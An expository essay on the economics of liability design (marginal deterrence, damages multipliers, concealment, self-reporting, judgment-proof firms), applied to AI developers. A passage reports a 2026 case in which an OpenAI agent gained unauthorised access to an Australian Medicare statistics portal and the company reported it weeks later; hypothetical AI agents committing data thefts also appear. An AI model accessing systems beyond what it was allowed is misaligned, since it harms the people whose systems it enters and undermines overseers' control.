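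Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, set out a simplified version of this model in which only monitoring is costly. An act of severity a does harm h(a) and gives the offender a benefit of t × b(a), where t is larger for people who gain more from offending. The authority detects a share μ of all acts and imposes a penalty f(a), which cannot exceed w. The offender increases severity until the extra benefit equals the extra expected penalty:

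t × b′(a) = μ × f′(a).

Let c be the cost of detecting every act. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, and the maximum penalty is high enough that the authority need not detect everyone, the best policy satisfies

h′(a) − μ × f′(a) = (c/w) × b′(a).

When monitoring is costly, the expected penalty rises by less than harm does. The gap is larger when monitoring is more expensive and smaller when the authority can impose a higher maximum penalty. If monitoring costs nothing, the expected penalty rises dollar for dollar with harm, as it does under strict liability. In a worked example by Crinò and colleagues, the expected penalty rises by a fraction t/(t + c/w) of the rise in harm, where t measures the person's gain from offending, c is the cost of monitoring and w is the maximum penalty. If c is a quarter of w, this fraction is 80% for the person who gains most (t = 1), 50% for someone with t =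 0.25, and close to zero for those who gain least.

The two products show why a lower penalty for minor harm can be useful. Suppose nobody can make the firm pay more than $35m for releasing B. If the expected penalty for A equals its harm of $10m, A earns $2m after liability and B earns $5m, so the firm chooses B. Cutting the penalty for A to $5m raises A's profit to $7m, so the firm switches to A, which prevents $90m of expected harm. The drawback is that a firm would now release a product that earned $6m and did $10m of harm.

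More harmful acts do not always deserve larger sanctions. In Wilde's 1989 working paper, they do in some special cases, but the result does not follow from the general model. When the sanctions are for different crimes, the result requires the authority's enforcement costs to be joint, as when the same patrol can catch people committing either crime. The cost of prison may help explain why the general result fails. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a longer sentence deters some people, but those it fails to deter spend longer in prison, which harms them and costs the state money. If very few people who commit a terrible act would respond to a longer sentence, the harm and expense of the extra years could outweigh the benefit of deterring those few.

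This is a weaker objection to graduated liability, because damages move money from one party to another. Polinsky and Shavell's basic model treats such payments as costless to society. A developer that pays $100m instead of $10m does not use up another $90m of society's resources.

### From chosen acts to accidental harm

A firm chooses a product and precautions, which together determine the probability of each level of harm. It rarely chooses to cause an accident, whereas a thief chooses how much to steal. Polinsky and Shavell find that essentially all the results of their basic theory of enforcement carry over to accidents, with expected harm replacing harm that is certain.

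An authority can penalise either the dangerous choice or the accident. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10m of harm. The authority could charge $1m for using the tank or $10m if it ruptures. A risk-neutral firm has the same incentive either way. The $1m charge is easier for a poor firm to pay and exposes the firm to less risk. But to set that charge, the authority needs to know how likely the tank is to rupture, which may depend on maintenance nobody can check.

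Suppose a firm is choosing between products A and B, and B would earn it $28m more before penalties. Each product has a 20% chance of causing an accident, which would do $50m of harm with A and $500m with B, so the expected harms are $10m and $100m. A flat charge of $150m per accident gives both products an expected penalty of $30m, so the firm chooses B. To make the firm prefer A, the penalty for a $500m accident must exceed the penalty for a $50m accident by more than $140m, since 20% of $140m is $28m.

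The same reasoning applies when many levels of harm are possible. Let S(h) be the probability that harm exceeds h. For a liability schedule L(h) without sudden jumps, the expected penalty is

E[L(h)] = L(0) + ∫ L′(h) × S(h) dh.

The slope L′(h) measures how much the firm gains by making harm above h less likely. If L(h) = h, the slope is one at every level of harm. If the slope is zero over some range, as it is above a payment ceiling, the firm gains nothing from limiting harm within that range.

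A change in the slope of the penalty also affects which risks the firm prefers. Suppose one design has a 20% chance of causing $50m of harm and another has a 2% chance of causing $500m. Expected harm is $10m for both, so a firm that pays for all harm is indifferent between them. If the firm instead pays in full up to $100m and only 20 cents for each further dollar, the penalty for the larger accident falls to $180m, and the second design's expected penalty falls to $3.6m. The firm would spend up to $6.4m to replace frequent small accidents with rare large ones, without reducing expected harm. If it paid $2 for each dollar of harm above $100m, the second design's expected penalty would be $18m, and the firm would spend up to $8m to use the first design instead.

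*Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* (*Review of Law and Economics*) combines chosen acts with accidental harm. Its model has a basic harm and an aggravated harm, and offenders can take a costly precaution that makes the aggravated harm less likely. When the authority wants offenders to take it, the fine for the basic harm should be less than their total wealth, even if that harm is severe.

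For example, suppose an accident has caused $80m of harm, and the firm can spend $2m to reduce the chance of much greater harm by four percentage points. The firm will spend the money only if the greater harm would cost it at least $50m more in damages. If a court can collect no more than $100m, it must charge $50m or less for the smaller accident to make the spending worthwhile. Charging the full $80m would give the firm more reason to prevent accidents, but the greater harm would then add at most $20m in damages, too little to justify spending $2m to contain the accident.

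### Evidence from American prison sentences

Crinò and colleagues found no earlier systematic study of whether real penalties follow the theory of marginal deterrence, so they tested the theory on US prison sentences. Their main sample is 8,071 inmates from a 2004 national survey who were arrested between 1953 and 2003. They ranked the inmates' offences on the 43-level scale in the federal sentencing guidelines, where attempted trespass is level 1, unarmed robbery is level 21 and first-degree murder is level 43. The average sentence is 30 times as long at the top level as at the bottom.

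However, longer sentences for worse crimes are weak evidence for the theory. Crinò and colleagues note that ancient legal codes also punished worse crimes more severely, and a legislature that cared only about retribution would do the same. They therefore tested two less obvious predictions of Mookherjee and Png's model: sentences should be longer where the maximum punishment is higher, and shorter where catching criminals costs more. They measured maximum punishment by whether there was a death penalty, and the cost of catching criminals by police wages.

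The study mainly compares inmates in different states who committed offences of the same level and were arrested in the same year. It also controls for differences among the inmates, such as age, previous imprisonment and use of a weapon, and for economic and social conditions in each state. In the 2017 working paper version, sentences were 20–30% longer in states with a death penalty, and a 10% increase in police wages was associated with a 3–6% reduction in sentence length. The most cautious estimates in the 2019 version are similar, with sentences 19% longer in states with a death penalty and 8% longer when police wages were one standard deviation lower.

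More punitive states might favour both the death penalty and long sentences for reasons unrelated to marginal deterrence. To address this, Crinò and colleagues compared each state with itself over time. The results pointed the same way, although few states changed their death penalty laws often enough to give precise estimates. In 2017 they also used each state's Republican vote share to try to isolate differences in death penalty laws that came from political preferences. This is not very convincing, because voters who support the death penalty may also want longer sentences for other crimes. In the 2019 version, they state that the relationships have no causal interpretation.

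These results concern how states punish crime. There is less evidence on whether offenders respond by committing less serious crimes. The 2017 version divided 40 states into two groups by how steeply sentences rose with the severity of the offence. In the steeper group, a one-standard-deviation increase in steepness was associated with an 8.6% lower average offence level. In the flatter group, there was no significant relationship.

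Each of these estimates uses data from only 20 states. The sample also left out inmates serving life sentences or awaiting execution, so a state that gave such sentences to more of its worst offenders could appear to have less serious crime. The abstract of the 2017 version presents the result as evidence consistent with effective marginal deterrence, but the abstract and conclusion of the 2019 version do not mention it.

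Companies may respond to graduated penalties more reliably than the people in this sample because they employ lawyers, compare the profits from several products before choosing one, and can often change a design if the expected damages are too high. But a developer has to estimate both the probability of an accident and the damages a court might award, perhaps for a kind of harm that has never occurred, while a criminal code specifies penalties in advance for acts that people mostly choose deliberately. The managers who choose the product may also leave before the company pays anything. The sentencing data cannot show how much a steeper liability schedule would change a company's choices.

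## Harm that goes undetected or unreported

Setting damages equal to the harm gives a firm the right incentive only if the firm pays every time it causes harm. Often it doesn't, because victims may not notice a loss or learn who caused it. Even when they do, they may lack proof, miss the deadline for suing, or decide that the claim isn't worth a lawyer's fee. If q is the probability that a firm has to pay for harm it has caused, a penalty of L costs the firm only q × L on average.

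### The damages multiplier

If q is one quarter in the $50m example, the expected penalty for an accident falls to $12.5m. Moderate care lowers the accident risk by six percentage points, which now saves the firm only $0.75m. That care costs $1m, so the firm takes none. The firm also releases products it should hold back. Without care it expects to pay $1.25m in penalties, so it would release a product worth $2m that does $5m of expected harm.

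To correct this, a court has to choose a penalty for which q × L = h, which gives

L = h/q.

When q is one quarter, the court multiplies damages by four and awards $200m, with $50m to compensate the victims and $150m in punitive damages. Bentham stated an early version of this rule, which follows from Becker's assumption that offenders respond to the expected punishment. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and on the defendant's wealth. On their view, a firm that causes a notorious accident should usually pay only ordinary damages, however badly it behaved, but a firm whose accident was discovered by luck should pay several times the harm.

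The court has to estimate q, which is difficult because undetected accidents cannot be counted. A rough estimate may be enough to induce care. If the court multiplies by four, the firm in the example takes moderate care as long as the true q is above about 8%. The decision to release the product is more sensitive to errors in the estimate. If the true q is 10%, the expected penalty for an accident is $20m, and the firm again releases the product worth $2m, although the care and expected harm cost society $3m.

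Firms also act on their own estimate of q, the probability that they will have to pay for harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell show that the perceived probability multiplied by the perceived penalty should equal the harm. If a firm causes $50m of harm and puts its chance of paying at 10%, when it is really 25%, the award would need to be $500m.

The multiplier can itself change q. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* includes claims too small to justify a lawsuit among the reasons injurers escape liability. Quadrupled damages would make some of those claims worth bringing. If q rose to one half as a result, the expected penalty would be $100m, twice the harm. So the court needs to know what q will be once victims expect the multiplier.

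### When large harms are easier to trace

An AI system that shuts down a power grid will attract investigators, but one that slightly underpays thousands of insurance claims may not. If large harms are easier to trace, the damages for them need a smaller multiplier. Suppose that, for the accident that causes either $10m or $410m of harm, the firm has to pay in 25% of the small cases and 80% of the large ones.

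| Harm | Chance of paying | Expected penalty without a multiplier | Correct multiplier | Award | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 25% | $2.5m | 4 | $40m | $10m |
| $410m | 80% | $328m | 1.25 | $512.5m | $410m |

A single multiplier would set the wrong expected penalty for at least one kind of accident. If the court multiplied all damages by four, the expected penalty for a large accident would be $1,312m, more than three times the harm. The containment measure from the earlier example, which reduces expected harm by $1.28m, would then be worth about $4.2m to the firm, so the firm might spend far too much on it. If the court multiplied all damages by 1.25, the expected penalty for a small accident would be only about $3.1m.

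### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

Sometimes victims know about a loss but can't trace it to one source. Suppose a developer's AI agents commit 40 data thefts and unrelated criminals commit another 60, all of equal size, but nobody can tell which are which. Civil courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. The probability that the developer's agents committed any given theft is 40%, so the developer pays for none of them. Applying a multiplier to damages doesn't help, because the developer is never held liable (q is zero).

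A court could instead make the developer pay 40% of the loss from every theft. Its total bill would equal the harm from the 40 thefts its agents committed. If better precautions cut those 40 thefts to 20, there would be 80 thefts in all, and the developer's share would fall to 25%, so it would pay the equivalent of 20 full losses. The court would need a good estimate of how many thefts the criminals commit, but it wouldn't need to see the developer's precautions.

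If the court fixed the share at 40% permanently, the same improvement would reduce the developer's bill only from 40 losses to 32, because each prevented theft would save it just 40% of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat proportional liability as a form of escape because the defendant pays only a fraction of the harm, and this is right when the fraction is fixed. A multiplier of 2.5 would restore the incentive for care, but before the improvement the developer would pay for all 100 thefts, including the 60 it did not cause.

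Private lawsuits work best when victims know who injured them. When they do not, an agency can search for the injurer, which Polinsky and Shavell see as a main reason for public enforcement.

### Escaping suit and being unable to pay

A firm may also pay less than the harm it causes because it lacks the money. In simple cases this has the same effect as escaping suit. A firm that pays $50m after one accident in four expects to pay $12.5m per accident, and so does a firm that pays after every accident but can never pay more than $12.5m. Both skip moderate care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the incentives are the same only if care affects the probability of an accident but not its severity, and if spending on care doesn't reduce the firm's ability to pay damages. They report that economists had treated the two problems as interchangeable. The incentives can differ because escaping suit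 reduces expected liability by the same proportion at every level of harm, whereas inability to pay caps it.

If a firm escapes liability three times in four, multiplying damages by four gives it the right incentive. The multiplier has no effect on the firm with $12.5m, because unmultiplied damages would already take everything it has.

When accidents vary in severity, multiplying damages can weaken a firm's incentive to limit their size. In the two-severity example, containment ought to be worth $1.28m to the firm. It is worth only $0.32m if the firm escapes liability for three accidents in four, whatever their size, and $0.29m if the firm always pays but never more than $100m. Quadrupling damages restores the full $1.28m for the firm that escapes liability. For the firm with the ceiling, it raises the penalty for a small accident from $10m to $40m but leaves the penalty for a large one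 at $100m, so the value of containment falls to $0.19m. The higher penalty does give this firm a stronger reason to avoid accidents altogether, and some economists have proposed punitive damages for firms that cannot pay in full. But a multiplier is a poor remedy for a payment ceiling if limiting the size of accidents matters.

Many firms will sometimes escape liability and also have a limit on what they can pay. If a firm pays only a quarter of the time and can never pay more than $100m, its expected penalty cannot exceed $25m, so no damages multiplier will give it the right incentive to prevent an accident that does more than $25m of harm.

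### Why larger penalties encourage concealment

The calculations above treat q as fixed, but a firm can often lower it by deleting records or by settling with victims in return for their silence. In 1990 the economist Arun Malik modelled offenders who spend money to avoid detection. He found that the largest possible fine may no longer be best, because a larger fine gives offenders more reason to avoid detection.

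Suppose that after a $50m accident the firm can spend $15m to hide the evidence, which cuts its chance of paying from 25% to 5%.

| Award | Expected cost of an accident if the firm does not hide it | Expected cost if it does | Firm's choice | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $12.5m | $17.5m | No care, no hiding | $5m |
| $70m | $17.5m | $18.5m | Moderate care, no hiding | $3m |
| $200m | $50m | $25m | Moderate care, hides accidents | $3.6m |

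The multiplier rule sets damages at $200m. At that level the firm hides every accident, because hiding one costs $15m and cuts the expected penalty from $50m to $10m. An award of $70m works better because it is just large enough to induce care and too small to make hiding worthwhile. The drawback is that the firm would still release the product, which is worth $2m, because it expects to spend only $1.7m on care and damages.

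These figures leave out the extra harm that victims may suffer if nobody warns them. They also assume that concealment costs money, but a company may save money by not looking for accidents. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Jennifer Arlen on companies that avoid monitoring their employees because what they discovered and reported could make them liable. A developer that keeps few logs of what its AI agents do might have the same motive, and an outsider could hardly tell whether it was avoiding liability or just saving money on logging.

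### A lower penalty for firms that report

A firm has a reason to report an accident if reporting costs it less than staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how to arrange this without weakening deterrence. Let r be the penalty for a firm that reports its accident and s the penalty for one that stays silent and gets caught. The firm reports if

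r ≤ q × s.

If r equals q × s, the firm reports the accident, which costs it the same on average as before, so it takes the same care. Their main model concerns people who choose whether to commit a harmful act, but they explain that the analysis also covers a firm that takes precautions and reports any accidents.

In the $50m example, with q at one quarter, a firm that reports the harm pays ordinary damages, so r is $50m. The multiplier applies only to a firm that kept quiet, which pays s, or $200m, if the harm is detected.

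The penalty for reporting should be only slightly below the expected penalty for not reporting. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so a $99 fine for those who report is enough to encourage reporting and barely reduces deterrence. A generous amnesty would weaken deterrence too much. If the firm in the $50m example owed only $10m after a report, it would report every accident but take no care, because moderate care would save it only $0.6m.

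Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of confession. The authority need not investigate firms that have already confessed, and those firms no longer face uncertainty about whether they will be caught. The second benefit matters only if firms are risk averse.

Reporting can also solve the concealment problem if the penalty for silence is high enough. If the firm can spend $15m to cut its chance of paying to 5%, a $200m penalty for silence is too low, because hiding the accident costs $25m on average and reporting it costs $50m. A $700m penalty raises the average cost of hiding to $50m ($15m plus 5% of $700m), so the firm can do no better than report. If it reports, it spends nothing on hiding and never pays the $700m. Kaplow and Shavell find that the best penalty for silence is the largest one possible, for much the same reason. But the firm must be able to pay it, and some chance of detection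 must remain. If hiding always succeeded, the firm would report only when reporting cost it less than $15m.

A firm might also report less harm than it caused. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several levels of harm, the authority most often investigates people who report no harm, investigates reports of larger harm less often, and never investigates reports that carry the highest penalty. Suppose a firm that reports an accident pays for the harm it admits to, the worst accident does $410m of harm, and a firm can pay at most $1bn. By their formula, the authority must investigate 41% of the firms that report nothing and about 40% of those that report a $10m accident. At lower rates, a firm that had caused $410m of harm would gain by hiding or understating it. Few regulators could investigate firms at close to these rates, and Kaplow and Shavell accept that the best affordable scheme leaves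 the most harmful act under-deterred.

Early reports can reduce the harm itself. Polinsky and Shavell mention toxic leaks, which are easier to contain if the authorities hear of them soon. In 1999 Robert Innes extended the theory of self-reporting to include this benefit. A firm that has reported an accident can clean up openly, but a firm that hides one may clean up only if it is caught, because warning the victims would reveal the accident. Suppose a prompt warning and $5m of remedial work would cut the harm from an accident from $50m to $20m. If a firm that reports is liable only for the remaining harm, it pays $25m in total, which is also the cost to society. The firm then pays for any harm that delay adds, at least if a court can measure that harm.

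### OpenAI's notice to the Australian government

A 2026 case involved a long delay and little measurable harm. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents released by the government and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

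The government did not detect the breach in the almost twelve weeks before OpenAI's email. Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). So q was probably low. The direct harm also appears small. Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregated data and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

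Damages equal to the measured harm would therefore have given OpenAI little reason to report the breach, or to hurry once it knew. (Whether damages should also cover harm the breach could have caused is a separate question.) The company did report it, possibly because it expected worse publicity if the news came out another way, though its motives are not public. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." He also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches.

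A penalty that grew with delay would have given OpenAI a reason to act faster, but its effect depends on whether delay is measured from the incident or from its discovery. OpenAI took about eight weeks to record the breach and at least four more to tell the government. If delay is measured from discovery, only the second period counts, and a company can avoid the penalty by never reviewing its logs. Measuring from the incident gives companies a reason to look sooner. But a company that discovers an old incident would already owe a large penalty, and it will keep quiet if that penalty exceeds the expected cost of silence.

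## When the penalty exceeds what the firm can pay

Many firms could not pay damages that are multiplied to make up for undetected harm, and some could not pay even for the harm itself. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages it may owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one because either would take everything. Let t be the most the firm can pay. Under a liability schedule L(h), the firm loses L(h) or t, whichever is smaller.

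In the $50m example, a firm with only $15m to lose takes no care. Without care it has a 10% chance of losing $15m, so its expected cost is $1.5m. Moderate care would cost $1m and leave $0.6m in expected liability, for a total of $1.6m. Because the firm takes no care, the expected cost to society is $5m instead of $3m. Moderate care is worthwhile only for a firm with more than about $16.7m to lose, which is also the smallest flat penalty that induces it.

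The firm also releases any product worth more than $1.5m, even though the product causes $5m of expected harm. Shavell imagines an electricity company that has only $100m at stake and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the firm with $15m took moderate care, full cover would cost $2m at a fair price, and 70% of that premium would pay for damages the firm could not pay itself. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm with assets below the harm buys no liability insurance. A risk-averse firm buys none until its assets reach a critical level. For a firm with square-root utility (a mild form of risk aversion) and a fixed 4% risk of owing $50m, that level is about $25.5m. A government can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell warns that firms may then take less care if insurers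 cannot observe their precautions.

### Preventing accidents and limiting their size

In early models of judgment-proof firms, care lowers the probability of an accident but not the size of the harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, add three cases. Care may reduce only the size of the harm, as when a noisy business is quieter at night. It may reduce both probability and size, as when a motorist slows down. Or the injurer may have a separate measure for each, such as better navigation to make a shipwreck less likely and lifeboats to make it less deadly.

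The table compares three firms that each face a 10% risk of a $50m accident if they spend nothing. Spending x (in millions of dollars) lowers expected harm to $5m × e^(−x) for all three, so each should spend $1.61m. The firms differ only in what the spending reduces.

| What care reduces | Spending with a $15m ceiling | Spending with a $25m ceiling | Spending with a $28m ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
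| Probability only | $0.41m | $0.92m | $1.03m |
| Size only | $0 | $0 | $1.61m |
| Both equally | $0 | $0.45m | $1.61m |

When care reduces only the probability of an accident, the firm's spending on care rises gradually with the amount it can pay, but when care reduces only the size, the firm takes either efficient care or none. With efficient care, the second firm's accident would do $10m of harm, which a firm with $25m could pay in full. But efficient care and the remaining liability would cost it $2.61m on average, whereas spending nothing and accepting a 10% chance of losing $25m costs $2.5m. If an accident would take everything the firm has, making it slightly smaller saves the firm nothing, so the firm has no reason to take partial care.

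Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that such a firm takes efficient care only if

t ≥ h(x\*) + x\*/p,

where h(x\*) is the harm that remains at efficient care and p is the fixed probability of an accident. The ceiling must therefore exceed the remaining harm by enough to make the care worth buying. In this example it must be at least $26.1m. When care reduces both probability and size, the firm still has a reason to prevent the accident that would ruin it, so it spends something at a $25m ceiling.

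When separate measures reduce the probability of an accident and the harm it causes, a firm that cannot pay for the full harm can spend too much on prevention. Suppose prevention lowers the probability as in the first row of the table, and the firm can also buy a safeguard for $0.5m that cuts the harm from $50m to $20m. The efficient plan is to buy the safeguard and spend $0.69m on prevention. A firm with $30m skips the safeguard. It then spends $1.10m on prevention, because any accident would take everything it has. Its accident risk is 3.3% instead of 5%, but expected harm is $1.67m instead of $1m. Its prevention spending is too high only compared with the best overall plan, since efficient prevention without the safeguard would cost $1.61m. A firm with less than $20m spends too little on both.

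### Changing the level of damages

The case for punitive damages here is that a firm's overpayment for small accidents makes up for its underpayment for large ones. This can work if firms control only the probability of an accident. If they control its size, punitive damages make it more expensive to remain solvent. In the table, the firm that controls only size takes efficient care at a $28m ceiling. If the court multiplied damages by 1.5, that firm would stop taking care altogether, because its cheapest way to stay solvent would cost $3.01m, while accepting insolvency would still cost $2.8m.

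Lowering damages can make a firm take more care. With a $20m ceiling and full damages, the same firm takes no care. If the court halved the damages, staying solvent would cost the firm $1.92m and accepting ruin would cost it $2m, so it would spend $0.92m on care. Halving damages would be a mistake for a richer firm, though, because it too would spend $0.92m instead of the efficient $1.61m.

Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays no damages, while any other firm owes them in full. In the $50m example, if the court could observe care, a firm with $15m would choose between spending $1m on moderate care and facing $1.5m in expected damages. It would take care, and so would any firm with more than $10m. Shavell reaches the same conclusion for accident probability, and Dari Mattiacci and de Geest extend it to all four cases. But negligence has this advantage only for care that a court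 can observe.

### Precautions that no capped schedule can induce

In the two-severity example, a schedule based only on harm gives the firm too little reason to take care if it can now pay at most $50m. An accident does $10m of harm nine times in ten and $410m otherwise. Under liability for actual harm, the firm pays $10m or $50m, which averages $14m per accident and leaves $36m of expected harm uncollected. Moderate care saves the firm 6% of $14m, or $0.84m, so the firm won't spend the $1m that this care requires.

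A flat charge of $50m for every accident raises that saving to $3m, and the firm takes moderate care. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prove that charging the average harm fully corrects the incentive for prevention if the ceiling is at least that high, as it is here. The court can also set this charge without knowing the firm's assets or the full distribution of harm, which it would need to know to set punitive damages.

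But the flat charge still gives the firm no reason to adopt the $1m containment measure. As before, a firm taking moderate care adopts it only if the penalty for a large accident is at least $312.5m higher than for a small one. For a firm taking no care, the difference must be at least $125m. If penalties are limited to between zero and $50m, the difference cannot exceed $50m, so no such schedule will induce containment.

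To induce both moderate care and containment, the court would need a ceiling of about $323m and a charge of about $10.4m for a small accident. To create the same differences between outcomes with the $50m ceiling, a government would have to pay the firm about $263m after each small accident and about $273m whenever there was no accident.

### The strongest schedule under a ceiling

A ceiling limits the total incentive that penalties can create, so the court has to decide which outcomes to penalise. Let f₀(h) be the probability of each outcome without a particular precaution and f₁(h) the probability with it. The precaution saves the firm

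Σ [f₀(h) − f₁(h)] × L(h)

in expected penalties. If the precaution makes an outcome less likely, the term in brackets is positive and a higher penalty strengthens the incentive. If it makes the outcome more likely, a higher penalty weakens the incentive. The strongest schedule therefore charges t for every outcome that care makes less likely, and nothing for the rest.

Under this schedule, the precaution saves the firm t × D, where D is the sum of the positive differences f₀(h) − f₁(h). No schedule under the ceiling can induce a precaution that costs more than t × D. For moderate care in the $50m example, D is 0.06, so a $1m cost requires a ceiling of $16.7m. For containment after moderate care, D is only 0.0032, which gives the $312.5m above.

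Suppose a different firm can pay at most $30m. It has a 10% risk of an accident and can't change that risk, but it can spend $1m on a measure that makes an accident less likely to be large.

| Harm from the accident | Share of accidents without the measure | Share with the measure | Actual harm, up to the ceiling | Strongest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 20% | 60% | $10m | $0 |
| $40m | 30% | 30% | $30m | $30m |
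| $100m | 50% | 10% | $30m | $30m |

Under liability for actual harm up to the ceiling, the measure lowers the average payment per accident from $26m to $18m. It saves the firm only $0.8m in expected payments, so the firm does not adopt it. The strongest schedule lowers the average payment from $24m to $12m. The saving is now $1.2m, and the firm adopts the measure, which prevents $3.6m of expected harm. (The measure does not affect the chance of a $40m accident, so the charge for that accident makes no difference to the incentive.)

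Robert Innes found a rule of this kind in 1990 for an investor who finances an entrepreneur and cannot observe the entrepreneur's effort. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) sets out a version in which neither side can lose more than a fixed amount. The best contract gives the entrepreneur nothing if output is below a threshold and all of the output if it is above. The investor wants to pay no more than necessary to induce effort, so the threshold may lie above the point at which effort starts to make an outcome more likely. *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?* (Malcomson, 2010) applies a similar principle to managers, whose limited liability makes it optimal to raise rewards for outcomes that are relatively more likely to follow from desirable actions.

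Innes later turned to liability itself, as the title of Innes (1999), *Optimal liability with stochastic harms, judgement-proof injurers, and asymmetric information*, indicates. Moving from finance to liability is straightforward in the simple model above. A firm keeps its assets if it causes little harm and loses them if it causes a lot.

### What the strongest schedule costs

A schedule that gives firms the strongest incentive to take care can still lead them to release products that cost society more than they are worth. In the last example, the firm expects to pay $1m for the measure and $1.2m in damages, or $2.2m in total. It would therefore release a product worth $3m, even though precautions and expected harm cost society $3.8m. Under ordinary capped liability, the firm would expect to pay $2.6m without the measure, so the stronger schedule would also bring products worth between $2.2m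 and $2.6m to market. Each product would do less expected harm than under ordinary liability, but victims of a $10m accident would receive nothing.

Charging the ceiling for every accident can instead keep a worthwhile product off the market. A firm whose accidents never do more than $10m of harm would expect to spend $3m under a flat $50m charge, including the cost of moderate care. It would therefore withhold a product worth $2m, even though the product's expected harm was only $1m.

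Sudden jumps in the penalty also encourage dishonest reporting. If the penalty is zero for harm below $40m and $30m for harm of $40m or more, a firm that has caused $40m of harm could avoid the $30m penalty by secretly paying a few victims enough to bring the recorded harm below $40m. Innes's original contract has the same weakness. As Chaigneau and colleagues explain, an entrepreneur just below the threshold could borrow money to inflate output, and an investor could gain by destroying output.

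Innes addressed this by requiring that neither side's payment fall as output rises. The entrepreneur then receives only the output above a fixed amount, as a borrower does after repaying a debt. Ordinary liability up to a ceiling puts a firm in a similar position, because it keeps whatever remains after paying for the harm.

A court can avoid the jump in the last example by charging nothing for the first $10m of harm, then a dollar for each further dollar of harm, up to a ceiling of $30m. The penalties for the three possible accidents are still $0, $30m and $30m, so the incentive for care does not change. With this schedule, secretly settling $1m of harm saves the firm at most $1m. Removing the jump would weaken the incentive in cases where the difference in harm that best indicates whether the firm took care is smaller than the ceiling.

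### How evidence of care can help

A risk-neutral firm that can pay in full needs no monitoring, but evidence of care can be valuable when penalties are capped. Suppose that after a $50m accident, an inspector reviews the safety logs and clears 80% of firms that took moderate care and 10% of those that took none. If a firm has only $15m, the court takes all of it unless the inspector clears the firm. The expected penalty is $1.35m without care and $0.12m with moderate care. The $1.23m difference exceeds the $1m cost of the precaution, even though the logs are unreliable.

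If the inspector cleared 55% of careful firms and 45% of careless ones, the logs would still contain some information, but using them would not strengthen the incentive. An accident followed by clearance would still be more likely without care (4.5%) than with it (2.2%), so the strongest schedule would charge the firm after an accident whether or not the inspector cleared it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove a corresponding result for contracts, showing that under limited liability a signal about effort can be informative and still have no value. In their example, a manager receives nothing after a corporate catastrophe, so there is no reason to investigate whether laziness or bad luck caused it.

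Reviewing the logs also lowers the firm's expected spending from $1.5m to $1.12m, so the firm has even less reason to withhold a harmful product. A fee for each release would correct this if the regulator could estimate the remaining expected harm.

### When bankruptcy subsidises care

These calculations assume that spending on care does not reduce what the firm can pay after an accident. This is reasonable if the ceiling is a legal cap, or if care consists of attention rather than money. But a firm that buys safety equipment has less cash left for its victims. Beard pointed out in 1990 that this can make a firm spend more on care, and even too much.

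Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the effect with a simple model. A firm with assets A that spends x on care can lose at most A − x in an accident. If an accident would bankrupt it, the firm minimises

x + p(x)(A − x).

Spending a dollar on care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, because with probability p(x) it would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway. The victims bear the rest of the cost.

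In the $50m example, this lowers the assets needed for moderate care from $16.7m to $16m. The subsidy is small because accidents are rare. With a 4% accident risk, a dollar of care costs the firm 96 cents. The subsidy is much larger when an accident is likely. If a firm with $45m could cut the risk of a $50m accident from 50% to 40%, it would pay up to $7.5m to do so, although the precaution removes only $5m of expected harm. A firm with $20m would pay up to $3.3m, which is still less than the harm removed.

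Miceli and Segerson find that care rises with the firm's assets, possibly beyond the efficient level, and then falls to that level once the firm can pay in full. Litigation costs complicate this pattern. If a lawsuit costs each side $2m, victims gain nothing by suing a firm with $4m or less. A firm with $4.3m might spend $0.3m on care to make itself not worth suing. A firm with $5m would have to spend $1m to do the same, and might prefer to take no care and risk the lawsuit.

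### Firms that put their assets out of reach

A firm can also choose how much it has to lose. If a company with $60m borrows $50m against its assets and pays the money to its shareholders, only $10m remains for the victims of a later accident. In the $50m example, the company then no longer has a reason to take moderate care. A company can also put a dangerous product in a subsidiary that has little money.

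Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners limited what victims could collect from them. In the 1990s, a taxi medallion, the licence to operate a cab, was worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, which gave the lender first claim on them, so victims who won in court could often collect little. Owners of large fleets also split their cabs among companies with two or three medallions each.

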